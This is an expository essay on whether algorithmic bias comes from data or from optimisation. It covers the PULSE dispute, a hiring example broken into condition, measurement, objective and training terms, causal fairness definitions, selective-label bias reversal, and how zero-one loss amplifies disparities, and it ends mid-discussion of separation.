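# Causal and optimisation-based explanations of algorithmic bias

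## Two explanations of why a model treats groups differently

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system treats some social groups systematically worse than others. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) cites face-analysis software that did much worse on dark-skinned women, and a risk score that more often wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk. Most such systems are now built with machine learning. A developer collects past examples, and a training algorithm fits a function, called the model, to them. The model then makes predictions about new people. When it treats groups differently, the difference may come from the examples or from what the training algorithm did with them.

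Suresh and Guttag invent a case in which it matters which of these explanations is true. A man who hires laboratory technicians trains a model on earlier résumés, and the ratings people gave them, to predict whether a candidate is suitable. The model rates far fewer women than men as suitable. He adds many more women's résumés and trains the model again, but gets the same result. A colleague has a model that misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She also adds more data on women, and this works because her original data included too few of them. The hiring model's problem was in the ratings, so adding more ratings from the same source repeated the pattern.

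Two kinds of explanation can account for the hiring model's lower scores for women. A causal explanation is that people rated women lower, perhaps for reasons unrelated to ability, and the model reproduced those ratings. It is causal because it follows a path from a candidate's sex to the rating in the training set. An optimisation-based explanation is that the algorithm was trained to make few mistakes on average, and a rule that does well on average can do badly for a small group. Another explanation of this kind is that a yes-or-no cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in job offers. Causal and optimisation-based explanations can both be true of the same model, though people often argue for one as if it excluded the other.

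### The dispute of June 2020

The best-known argument of this sort began on 20 June 2020, when a Twitter user gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University, and got back a white man. PULSE takes a blurry face and searches the output of an image generator, StyleGAN, for a sharp face that matches the blurry one when shrunk. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system with data from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes her reply.

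LeCun's full position was more careful than his first tweet. In the thread that Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient, an AI magazine, LeCun denied having said that *only* data cause bias. He listed features, architecture, objective function and deployment as further causes, but held that PULSE's bias came from its data. He argued more generally that engineers used to build their assumptions into a model by designing its input features by hand, whereas deep networks take raw inputs, which largely removes this source of bias and leaves the data as the main one. His preferred fix was to show the network equal numbers of each category during training. Someone replied that this is also an algorithmic choice, which seems right and suggests that the line between data and algorithm is hard to draw even for someone who relies on it.

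Gebru's objection was only partly about algorithms. In a conference tutorial that month, she said that the field had understood the need for more diverse datasets but stopped there, ignoring social and structural problems. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She was concerned with what people build and whom they use it on, and analysing a model's internals cannot settle that. Other critics made a narrower, testable claim that loss functions and training algorithms also add bias.

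PULSE's creators thought its bias was probably inherited from StyleGAN's data. But The Verge reported in June 2020 that the artist Mario Klingemann had got more non-white faces from the same generator and the same blurry picture of Obama by starting the search at different random points. He had produced only a handful of images. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran a more systematic experiment with cats and dogs. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats and had PULSE restore pictures eight pixels across. It turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only 1 of 500 cats into a dog. These results roughly match LeCun's prediction about Senegal.

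They then kept the data and changed the method. Posterior sampling picks a reconstruction at random, with each candidate's chance equal to its probability given the blurry picture. On the mostly-dog generator, it got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong, so the error counts were far less lopsided than before, with the same data. But the error rate was still much higher for cats, at 56% (70 of 125), than for dogs, at 12% (59 of 500).

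Jalal and colleagues also use a calculation to show why aiming for accuracy favours the majority. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that the pictures are so blurred that any one cat is at most twice as likely as any one dog to produce a given picture. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, whatever the picture. A program designed to be right as often as possible will therefore output a dog every time. Cats fall from 20% of the data to 0% of the output without any error in the data or the arithmetic. PULSE does not compute these probabilities, so the calculation is an idealisation of what it does.

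The same pattern holds for faces. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, trained five reconstruction methods twice, once on a racially balanced collection and once on a subset in which more than 80% of the faces were labelled white. They then counted how often a classifier assigned the restored face to a different race from the original. For a diffusion-based method called DDRM, the rate was 68% after training on the mostly white set and 36% after training on the balanced one. For posterior sampling it hardly moved, from 33% to 31%. PULSE went from 65% to 59%. When they gave the balanced version of PULSE blurs with no racial information in them, it produced almost only faces that the classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic, and none that it labelled white. Balancing the data did not balance the output. (The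 balanced collection was also about four times larger, so some of the improvement may come from size.)

Sara Hooker, then at Google, made the general case against LeCun's first tweet in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021). She rejects the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, arguing that models can amplify that bias and that some designs do so more than others. In the opening paragraphs, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, she notes that resampling or reweighting the data is costly and requires the developer to know in advance which characteristics matter, and to have labels for them and all their proxies. Those labels are often unavailable, and a design change may not need them. A summary by FinRegLab, a finance research organisation, mentions two design choices that can affect accuracy for under-represented groups: how long training runs,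 and the use of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect individual records. Hooker's argument establishes that design can contribute to bias, but how much it contributes in a given system has to be measured, which requires some definitions.

### The hiring model in more exact terms

The *protected attribute* A is the characteristic for which unequal treatment is suspect, here the candidate's sex. The *underlying condition* Z is whether the candidate would do the job well, which is what the employer wants to know. The *label* Y is the human rating the employer has on record. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes the label as a potentially noisy reflection of an unobserved condition. A *disparity* is the difference between two groups in the average of some quantity. If raters call 50% of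 men and 40% of women suitable, the disparity in the label is 10 percentage points.

Training needs a *loss function* ℓ, a penalty for wrong predictions. The simplest charges 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, looks for the function f that makes the average penalty on the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

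Here x₁ is the first résumé and y₁ is its rating. Neither A nor Z appears in the formula, so it does not reward the model for treating the sexes alike or for judging ability correctly when the rating is wrong.

The *best predictor* is the function with the lowest expected loss over the whole population, given the available features and unlimited data. With the simple penalty above, it passes a candidate whenever the probability of a good rating, given the résumé, exceeds one half. If the penalty for wrongly passing someone is three times the penalty for wrongly rejecting someone, the threshold rises to three quarters.

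Causal accounts instead need a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable is produced from others, which can be drawn as a graph of arrows. In the hiring case, one equation might make the rating depend on ability, sex and chance. If sex has its own arrow into the rating, raters mark equally able men and women differently. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, an experimenter could put a woman's name on a man's résumé, change nothing else, and see whether the rating drops. A drop would show that the name affected the rating, whereas the observation that women have lower ratings could have several causes.

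### Two things that "optimisation" can mean

Someone who blames optimisation for the hiring model's behaviour could mean that the best predictor itself treats women worse because of the loss function, the threshold or the features, or that training never reached the best predictor. Training uses finite data, a model of limited capacity and a limited number of steps, so the solution it finds may be further from the best one for women than for men. Papers tend not to distinguish these two claims, although they have opposite practical consequences. More data and longer training generally bring a model closer to the best predictor, which reduces the disparity if training caused it but increases it if the best predictor has the larger disparity.

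Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They call discrimination aleatoric when it is inherent in the data distribution, and epistemic when it comes from decisions during model development. They measure the aleatoric part by calculating how well a model could perform under fairness constraints if its developer knew the distribution perfectly. The epistemic part is the gap between that limit and an actual model's performance. On the standard tabular datasets, which they describe as overused, the best existing fairness methods removed most of the epistemic part. Data with missing values left more room for improvement. They measure accuracy under a fairness constraint, so their categories do not translate exactly into disparities, but they also use perfect knowledge of the data as the dividing line.

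### Where the disparity enters

Write D(Q) for the disparity in a quantity Q, B for the best predictor's decisions, and M for the trained model's. Then

D(M) = D(Z) + [D(Y) − D(Z)] + [D(B) − D(Y)] + [D(M) − D(B)]

The identity holds trivially, since everything on the right cancels except D(M), but it is useful for naming the parts of the disparity. The *condition* term, D(Z), is the disparity in ability itself. The *measurement* term, D(Y) − D(Z), is what the ratings add. The *objective* term, D(B) − D(Y), is what the loss function, threshold and features add, even for a perfect learner. The *training* term, D(M) − D(B), is what finite data and imperfect fitting add. The condition and measurement terms sum to the inherited disparity, which is already in the labels, and the objective and training terms sum to the introduced disparity.

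Here is the sum with invented numbers for the hiring model:

| | Men | Women | Disparity (points) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job well (Z) | 50% | 48% | 2 | condition: 2 |
| Rated suitable (Y) | 50% | 40% | 10 | measurement: +8 |
| Pass rate, best predictor (B) | 55% | 38% | 17 | objective: +7 |
| Pass rate, trained model (M) | 56% | 35% | 21 | training: +4 |

Of the 21 points, 10 are inherited and 11 introduced. Adding more women's résumés, as the man in the story did, affects only the 4 points in the training term. The same remedy worked for the heart-attack model because nearly all of its disparity was in that term. Terms can also be negative. A badly trained model may pass men and women at equal rates because its errors happen to offset the disparity in the ratings, and better training would then make the pass rates unequal.

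The sum shows where the disparity changes but does not by itself establish why. If the employer found raters who judged only ability, the measurement term would fall from 8 to zero, but the model's disparity would not necessarily fall by 8 points. The labels would be only 2 points apart, so the threshold would have a smaller gap to enlarge, and the objective term would probably shrink too. Knowing by how much requires making the change or having a causal model of its effects.

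Nobody observes Z, which is also a problem. A 10-point gap in ratings is equally consistent with prejudiced raters judging equally able men and women, and with fair raters judging women who had fewer chances to learn the work. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that for any dataset one can construct opposing causal models that agree with everything observed, so every method for measuring or removing bias rests on causal assumptions. To divide the 10 points between condition and measurement, the employer needs information from outside the ratings, such as how the people hired later performed.

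The boundary between the training term and the rest of the sum is easier to use. Jones and Glocker define dataset bias as bias that would show up even in a "perfect" model, one with no error on its biased training data or on new data of the same kind. We can therefore test any claim about where a disparity comes from by asking whether a perfect model trained on the same data would show it. If it would not, the disparity belongs in the training term. A perfect hiring model would still show most of the disparity, but a perfect heart-attack model would not show it.

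A yes does not rule out the algorithm as a cause. The program that always outputs dogs is a perfect learner that has the exact probabilities, yet a different rule applied to the same data would have produced some cats. The objective term depends on both the data and the choice of what to optimise. Much of the PULSE dispute was probably about this term. LeCun could point out that different data would reverse the bias, and his critics could point out that a different method would reduce it. Later experiments confirmed both claims.

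### Location and responsibility

Even a complete sum of this kind does not settle who is responsible for the result. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) treats the location of a bias and the responsibility for it as separate questions. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so the bias was in the sorting rule, and correcting the data would not have removed it. No one seems to have intended the bias, and Stinson considers it a grey area whether the boards should have foreseen it.

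The students' chant was about a model that officials used to adjust teachers' grades when the pandemic cancelled Britain's school-leaving exams. The model tied pupils' grades so closely to their school's past results that no pupil could get a top grade at a school that had never had one. Stinson places the bias in the model, since the data included every school's record. On responsibility, Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have known about. Locating the bias isn't enough to show who was reckless or negligent. In the invented hiring example, the ratings account for 8 points, but the raters may have marked women down without noticing, and the negligent person may be the manager who treated their ratings as facts about ability.

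## Theory: how the process that produced the data creates disparities

In the hiring example, people rated 50% of the men and 40% of the women as suitable. Researchers use causal theory to try to divide this 10-percentage-point gap among the routes by which a candidate's sex could have become associated with the rating. Some routes may be discriminatory and others harmless, so the division matters to anyone deciding what to do about the gap.

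### The standard fairness model

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simple graph called the standard fairness model. It contains the protected attribute A, the outcome Y and two groups of other variables. *Mediators*, W, are variables that A may influence and that may in turn influence Y, such as work experience. *Confounders*, C, are associated with A but not caused by it, such as age in a pool where most of the older candidates are men. Arrows run from A directly to Y, from A to W, from W to Y, and from C to both W and Y. A two-headed arrow between C and A means that they are associated for some reason the graph does not specify.

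An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, and the influence could be zero. The graph's assumptions are in the arrows it leaves out. For example, it includes no hidden cause of both experience and ratings, such as a parent who works in the industry. If such a cause exists, the calculations below are wrong.

The same graph fits COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race is A, age and sex are confounders, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The share of people classified as high-risk was 9 percentage points higher among non-white people than among white people. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that an analyst can divide up this gap without knowing how the mediators affect one another, as long as the analyst knows which variables are confounders and which are mediators.

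### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women. Write Y(1) for the rating a candidate would get if A were set to 1, and W(1) for the experience the candidate would then have. Y(1, W(0)) is a mixed case: the raters see a man, but his experience is what it would have been if he were a woman. With E for an average over all candidates, the three effects are

direct = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)]

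indirect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(0))]

spurious = (E[Y | A=1] − E[Y(1)]) − (E[Y | A=0] − E[Y(0)])

The direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to the observed disparity, E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0]. The direct effect is the change in Y when only the raters' view of the candidate's sex changes. The indirect effect is the change in Y when only the candidate's experience changes. The spurious effect is the part of the disparity that would remain if sex had no influence on anything, because the men in the pool also differ from the women in age.

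Here is the calculation for the hiring example, with invented numbers. Half the candidates are men. Laboratory experience (W=1) is found among 60% of men and 40% of women, and 50% of men and 30% of women are over forty (C=1). To keep the sums short, age has no effect on experience. The chance of a good rating is

0.31 + 0.05 × A + 0.15 × W + 0.10 × C

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
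| Men, as observed | 0.31 + 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Women, as observed | 0.31 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.3 | 0.40 |
| E[Y(1)] | 0.31 + 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 | 0.49 |
| E[Y(0)] | 0.31 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.4 | 0.41 |
| E[Y(1, W(0))] | 0.31 + 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.4 | 0.46 |

The last three rows use the age mix of the whole pool, in which 40% are over forty, because changing a candidate's sex would not change their age. The direct effect is 0.46 − 0.41, or 5 points. The indirect effect is 0.49 − 0.46, or 3 points. The spurious effect is (0.50 − 0.49) − (0.40 − 0.41), or 2 points.

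This division differs from the earlier one between condition and measurement. The 3 points mediated by experience belong to the condition term if experience makes people better technicians, and to the measurement term if raters merely like to see it on a résumé.

In practice the analyst does not know the equation and has to estimate the effects from records. For the direct effect, Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give what is known as the mediation formula:

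Σ (E[Y | A=1, w, c] − E[Y | A=0, w, c]) × P(w | A=0, c) × P(c)

For each combination of experience w and age c, the sum compares men and women with that experience and age. It weights each comparison by how common that experience is among women of that age and how common that age is in the pool. The sum equals the direct effect only if the graph's assumptions about hidden causes are correct.

A protected attribute can have a strong effect even when the observed gap is close to zero. Nabi and Shpitser give a hypothetical example in which criminal conviction is the protected attribute and sex is the confounder. An employer hires 20% of men without a conviction and 6% of men with one, compared with 5% and 1% of women. A conviction therefore reduces anyone's chances by at least 70%. But the employer prefers men, and 99% of the men in the pool have a conviction, compared with only 1% of the women.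 This confounding hides the discrimination almost completely, because the observed hiring rates are 5.95% for people with convictions and 5.15% for people without. In a trial that assigned convictions at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%.

A correct causal analysis can miss disparities that cancel out if it looks only at averages. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that puts young women at a 20-point disadvantage against young men, and older men at a 20-point disadvantage against older women. With equal numbers of young and old applicants, the average direct effect of gender is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals both disadvantages.

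### Why statistics alone cannot separate the explanations

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Plečko and Bareinboim give two simplified models that produce this gap. In both, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. In the first model, the university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, whatever their sex, so the whole gap is indirect. In the second, it ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women, so the whole gap is direct. A court that knew only the size of the gap could not tell whether the university discriminated, but it could if it also saw admissions by department. The example therefore shows that the gap is too crude a statistic to settle the question, not that the data cannot settle it.

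Even knowing the full joint distribution of the variables does not settle some disputes about what causes a disparity. Suppose a bank considers only an applicant's neighbourhood, and lends to 70% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 30% from another. Two religious groups are equally large, with 80% of one living in the first neighbourhood and 80% of the other in the second. The bank then lends to 62% of one group and 38% of the other. If people choose a neighbourhood because of their religion, the 24-point gap is an indirect effect of religion. If people instead adopt the religion of the neighbourhood they grew up in, the gap is spurious, and converting would not change anyone's chances of a loan. The joint distribution of religion, neighbourhood and loans is the same in both cases.

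Any criterion that an analyst computes from the bank's table must therefore have the same value in both. This applies to *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates, and to *equality of opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Knowing when people moved and when they converted would help, but the table does not contain this information about how the data arose.

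### Counterfactual fairness

The language of interventions also allows a definition of fairness for one person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor Ŷ *counterfactually fair* if, for everyone with features x in group a, and for every prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X=x, A=a)

Both sides concern the same person, whose actual features and group appear after the bar. To check the condition, an analyst first infers the person's unobserved background factors, U, from the recorded data. The analyst then changes A in the structural equations and recomputes everything that depends on A, including the features. The definition thus takes into account that a woman without laboratory experience might have had it if she had been a man.

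A predictor always passes if it uses only variables that A does not influence. Few recorded features qualify when A is race or sex, so in practice the developer estimates U and predicts from the estimate.

One of Kusner and colleagues' examples shows how hiding A from a model can make it less fair. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a model that uses only the car's colour overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, a model given both race and colour can subtract the influence of race on colour and recover the driver's aggressiveness, which makes it counterfactually fair.

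They also tried the method on records of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.873 with every feature included and 0.894 without race and sex. One fair predictor used only the part of earlier grades and test scores that race and sex did not predict, and its error was 0.918. Another used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and its error was 0.929. The fair predictors were therefore modestly less accurate. The test of whether the ordinary models were unfair assumed that their own causal model of law school was correct, so the result illustrates the method but is weak evidence about law schools.

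Plečko and Bareinboim object that counterfactual fairness depends only on the total effect of A, in which opposite effects can cancel. In their example, women at a company do better work than men, which should earn them higher pay, but a biased executive adds the same amount to men's salaries. The company satisfies counterfactual fairness despite this discrimination, because every employee earns exactly what he or she would have earned as the other sex.

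### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness also counts every effect of the protected attribute A as unfair, including the effect of sex on admission through the choice of department, for which many people would not blame Berkeley. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different only along the unfair paths. If every path is unfair, this reduces to counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes.

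Nabi and Shpitser similarly define discrimination as a path-specific effect along paths that someone has forbidden. This effect compares the average outcome when A is set to 1 along the forbidden paths and 0 along the others with the average outcome when A is set to 0 everywhere. The direct effect is the special case in which only the arrow from A to Y is forbidden. They point out that this matches a definition from an American appeals court, which considered whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same".

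In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Chiappa and Gillam work through a case with two mediators, M and L, where M also influences L. If the direct arrow and the arrow from A to M are unfair, but the arrow from A to L is fair, the unfair effect is

θ(A→Y) + θ(A→M) × [θ(M→Y) + θ(M→L) × θ(L→Y)]

where each θ is the coefficient on one arrow. M carries the unfairness onwards by two routes, so removing the direct arrow and ignoring the rest would not be enough.

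In the hiring example, an employer who considers only the direct arrow unfair finds 5 points of discrimination. If women have less experience because supervisors kept giving laboratory placements to men, the employer may count that path as well, which raises the total to 8 points, even though the data are the same. Nabi and Shpitser say that which paths are unfair depends on the domain. For example, failing a fitness test may be a fair reason to reject someone for construction work, but not for accounting.

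### Three ways for a dataset to be biased

The graphs so far treat the outcome as given. With medical images, it also matters how a disease appears in the scan and how someone labelled it. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) separate these steps. The underlying condition Z causes signs of disease in the scan, X_Z, and leads to the label Y, here a recorded diagnosis. The patient's group A affects other features of the scan, X_A, such as skin colour or the marks of a particular scanner. The basic graph has only three arrows: A → X_A, Z → X_Z and Z → Y.

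Nothing in this graph connects the group's traces with the diagnosis. Jones and Glocker use that to define an *unbiased distribution* as one in which

P(y | x_Z) = P(y | x_Z, x_A)

for all values. Once a predictor has the signs of disease, the traces of the group add nothing. Any path from A to Z, to X_Z or to Y breaks this condition, and each of the three has its own name.

A *prevalence disparity* is a path from A to Z, so that P(Z | A) differs between groups. Suppose that 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, and that a faint mark on the scan is twice as likely in patients with the disease. By Bayes' rule, an older patient with the mark has the disease with probability 46%, and a younger one with probability 18%. A perfect model will therefore use signs of age as well as the mark. Doctors probably want this when the disease is Alzheimer's, for which age is a real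 risk factor. As an example of an unfair disparity, Jones and colleagues give a set of skin-lesion images in which race is correlated with disease only because some groups have worse access to dermatology clinics.

With a *presentation disparity*, the path runs from A to X_Z, and the same condition looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, A) depends on A. For example, breast cancer looks different in men and women because of the density of the tissue. A model should learn this difference, but not that patients in one region appear sicker on ultrasound because their doctors refer them later. This mechanism is easy to overlook because the relation between scan and label can differ between groups even when the labels are perfectly accurate and equally common in both. The disease may also be harder to detect in one group for physical reasons, in which case unequal accuracy is poor evidence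 that the model was badly trained.

An *annotation disparity* is a path from A to Y that bypasses the condition. Equally ill people get different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) depends on A. This is unfair when, for example, a language model labels chest X-rays from the radiologists' reports and is more accurate on English reports than on Spanish ones. Using health-care costs as a label for illness, which one of the later audits examines, can have the same structure. Annotation disparities may also be fair. Doctors take age into account when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases, so two patients with the same scan can rightly get different diagnoses.

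Jones and colleagues suggest telling fair paths from unfair ones by imagining an unbiased setting in which the model might be used, and considering whether each path would still exist there. They call this guide simplistic, but it turns fairness into a problem of distribution shift, in which the fairest model is the one that would perform best if every unfair path disappeared. However, someone still has to decide what an unbiased setting would be like. Unequal access to clinics, for example, may well persist wherever the model is used, but that would not make it fair.

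### Labels that exist only for some people

The selection of people into the dataset can create all three disparities without any arrow from A. If both race and severity affect who reaches a clinic, they will be associated among its patients even if they are unrelated in the population. A common case is *selective labels*, which are recorded only if someone takes a particular action. Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees people's work only if it hires them.

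Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that a model trained on the results of biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of inheriting it. In their model, police officers see everything in the official record and also things it leaves out, such as how a pedestrian behaves. A discriminatory officer acts as if searching a Black pedestrian brought an extra benefit, τ. The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses k from each search, and so searches white pedestrians when the probability of finding contraband is at least k, and Black pedestrians when it is at least k − τ.

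The proof is short. Take Black pedestrians with the same recorded features, and let μ be the share of them who carry contraband. The officer sees one person's behaviour and revises the probability to μ + u. The search goes ahead if u is at least k − τ − μ. A model that learns from the searches, without seeing u, will therefore predict

μ + E[u | u ≥ k − τ − μ]

As τ rises, the cutoff falls. The extra people searched have lower values of u than those the officer already searched, so the average u falls, and so does the predicted risk. The cutoff for white pedestrians does not depend on τ, so their predictions stay the same. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

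Suppose a quarter of the pedestrians in each group behave in a way that implies a 5% chance of carrying contraband, and the chances for the other quarters are 15%, 25% and 35%. The true average is 20% in both groups.

| Officers search above | Share searched | Contraband found per search | Contraband found per person in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 35% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
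| 10% | 75% | 25% | 18.75% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

If officers use the 30% threshold for white pedestrians and search every Black pedestrian, a model trained on the searches estimates the risk at 35% for white people and 20% for Black people. The estimate for white people is far too high, while the estimate for Black people is accurate because searching all of them produced a representative sample.

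The other columns show how easily the result changes. In the second column, the developer trains the model to predict whether officers *would search* someone, and more bias means higher scores for Black pedestrians. The same happens in the last column, where the developer counts everyone who was not searched as innocent. Rambachan and Roth prove that the model inherits the bias in both cases. Bias reversal requires that the developer train only on people with a known outcome, that the officers act on information missing from the record, and that their bias work like an extra payoff. Other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping or noisier judgments about one group, may have different effects. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate, which they are not if officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones.

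The theorem also assumes that the model takes each person's race as an input. If the other features reveal race perfectly, leaving it out changes nothing. If they reveal it only partly, leaving it out can widen or narrow the gap between the groups' predictions.

They illustrated the theory with records of more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the information unavailable to the model, then deleted some of the searches to imitate police forces with different amounts of racial bias. As the bias grew, a model trained on what the remaining searches found put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more there. Because the simulated officers follow the threshold rule by construction, this shows that the mechanism works with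 realistic features, not that it operated in New York.

In hiring, a biased manager produces fewer labels for the group at a disadvantage, and the reversal still occurs. If women have to meet a higher standard, those hired will be unusually good, and a model trained on job performance will overestimate female applicants in general. The same problem affects the earlier suggestion that an employer could check biased ratings against how the people hired later performed, because those performance records also come from a selected group.

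### No fair lunch

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones et al.) makes an argument about fairness similar to the well-known "no free lunch" result that no learning method is best for every problem. Since opposing causal models can fit the same dataset, a remedy that is right under one will be wrong under another. In a dataset of medical scans labelled with diagnoses, one group may have more diagnoses because its members are ill more often, in which case ordinary training is suitable. If the group has more diagnoses because doctors diagnose its members more readily, ordinary training reproduces the doctors' error. Scans that showed beyond doubt who was ill might reveal which explanation is right, but they would also make the diagnoses unnecessary as labels.

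Even experiments cannot fully test claims about individuals. Suppose employers receive résumés with randomly assigned names and call back half of the men and half of the women. The name may have made no difference to any employer's decision, or half the employers may call back only men and the other half only women. Kusner and colleagues accept that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, and that the untestable parts of a causal model are conjectures.

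This weakens the claim that causal analysis finds the source of a bias. The analyst assumes a causal graph, and the calculation gives the size of each effect if that graph is correct. In the loan example, someone who believes that religion determines where people live will calculate an indirect effect of 24 points, and someone who believes the reverse will calculate zero. Nothing in the bank's table would suggest to either of them that they were wrong.

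The usual reply is that nobody can avoid such assumptions. A developer who enforces equal approval rates, or who trains a model in the ordinary way, has also taken a position on which differences are legitimate. A causal graph at least makes that position explicit, so others can criticise it, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) names this as a main benefit of the approach. This is a good defence of causal analysis as a way to argue about where a bias came from, but a clearly stated assumption can still be false, and people who never see the graph can mistake a figure such as "5 points of direct discrimination" for a measurement.

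When the data do not determine an effect, *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates the highest and lowest values consistent with the data and the graph. Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure than apply a correction that might preserve the discrimination. New evidence can also replace some of the assumptions. The employer in the hiring example could run the name-swapping experiment described earlier, which would test the 5 direct points even if the graph had missed a hidden cause of experience and ratings. It would not test the 3 points that run through experience, because changing the name on a résumé does not change the experience listed on it.

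## Theory: what the best predictor adds to the disparity in its labels

The graphs in the previous section show how the labels came about, but not what happens when a model is trained on them. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) add the prediction Ŷ and the loss to the graph. Arrows run into the prediction from the features the model receives, and into the loss from the prediction and the label. Including the loss lets the researchers work out how the best predictor would treat each group and compare its disparity with the disparity in the labels. The difference between the two is the objective term from the hiring example.

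### How one percentage point becomes sixty

Ashurst and colleagues call their measure *introduced total variation*:

|D(Ŷ)| − |D(Y)|

Introduced total variation is the size of the disparity in the predictions minus the size of the disparity in the labels. It differs from the objective term only in leaving out which group is ahead. If the labels favoured men by 10 points and the predictions favoured women by 10 points, introduced total variation would be zero, while the objective term would be −20.

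Their opening example is a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test from their degree subject alone. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The pass rate is therefore 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a disparity of 0.012 in the label.

Suppose the loss is *squared error*, (Y − Ŷ)², where Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The best prediction is then the average label of people with the same features, which is 0.51 for a mathematician and 0.49 for a statistician. The average prediction is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, so the disparity is still 0.012. Now suppose the loss is *zero-one loss*, a penalty of 1 for each mistake. The best predictor passes every mathematician and fails every statistician, because each guess is slightly more likely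 to be right than wrong. It passes 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the disparity is now 0.6 and introduced total variation is 0.588.

The larger gap brings almost no gain in accuracy. If half the applicants are men, the rule that fails every statistician is right 51% of the time, and a rule that passed everyone would be right 50% of the time. Zero-one loss does not penalise the gap, so one extra point of accuracy is enough to favour the rule that fails every statistician.

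Developers rarely minimise zero-one loss directly. They usually train on squared error or cross-entropy, which both reward accurate probabilities, and the probabilities are later converted into yes-or-no decisions. Ashurst and colleagues point out that a cutoff at one half reproduces the zero-one result. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model's scores add nothing to the disparity in the data, even though the employer's decisions multiply it by fifty. The employer could avoid this by accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score, but would then be rejecting people by lottery.

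A common fairness criterion, *separation* (also known as equalised odds), rules out introduced total variation when the label is yes-or-no. A model satisfies separation if its predictions do not depend on the group among people who have the same label. It follows that

D(Ŷ) = D(Y) × (average prediction when Y = 1 − average prediction when Y = 0)

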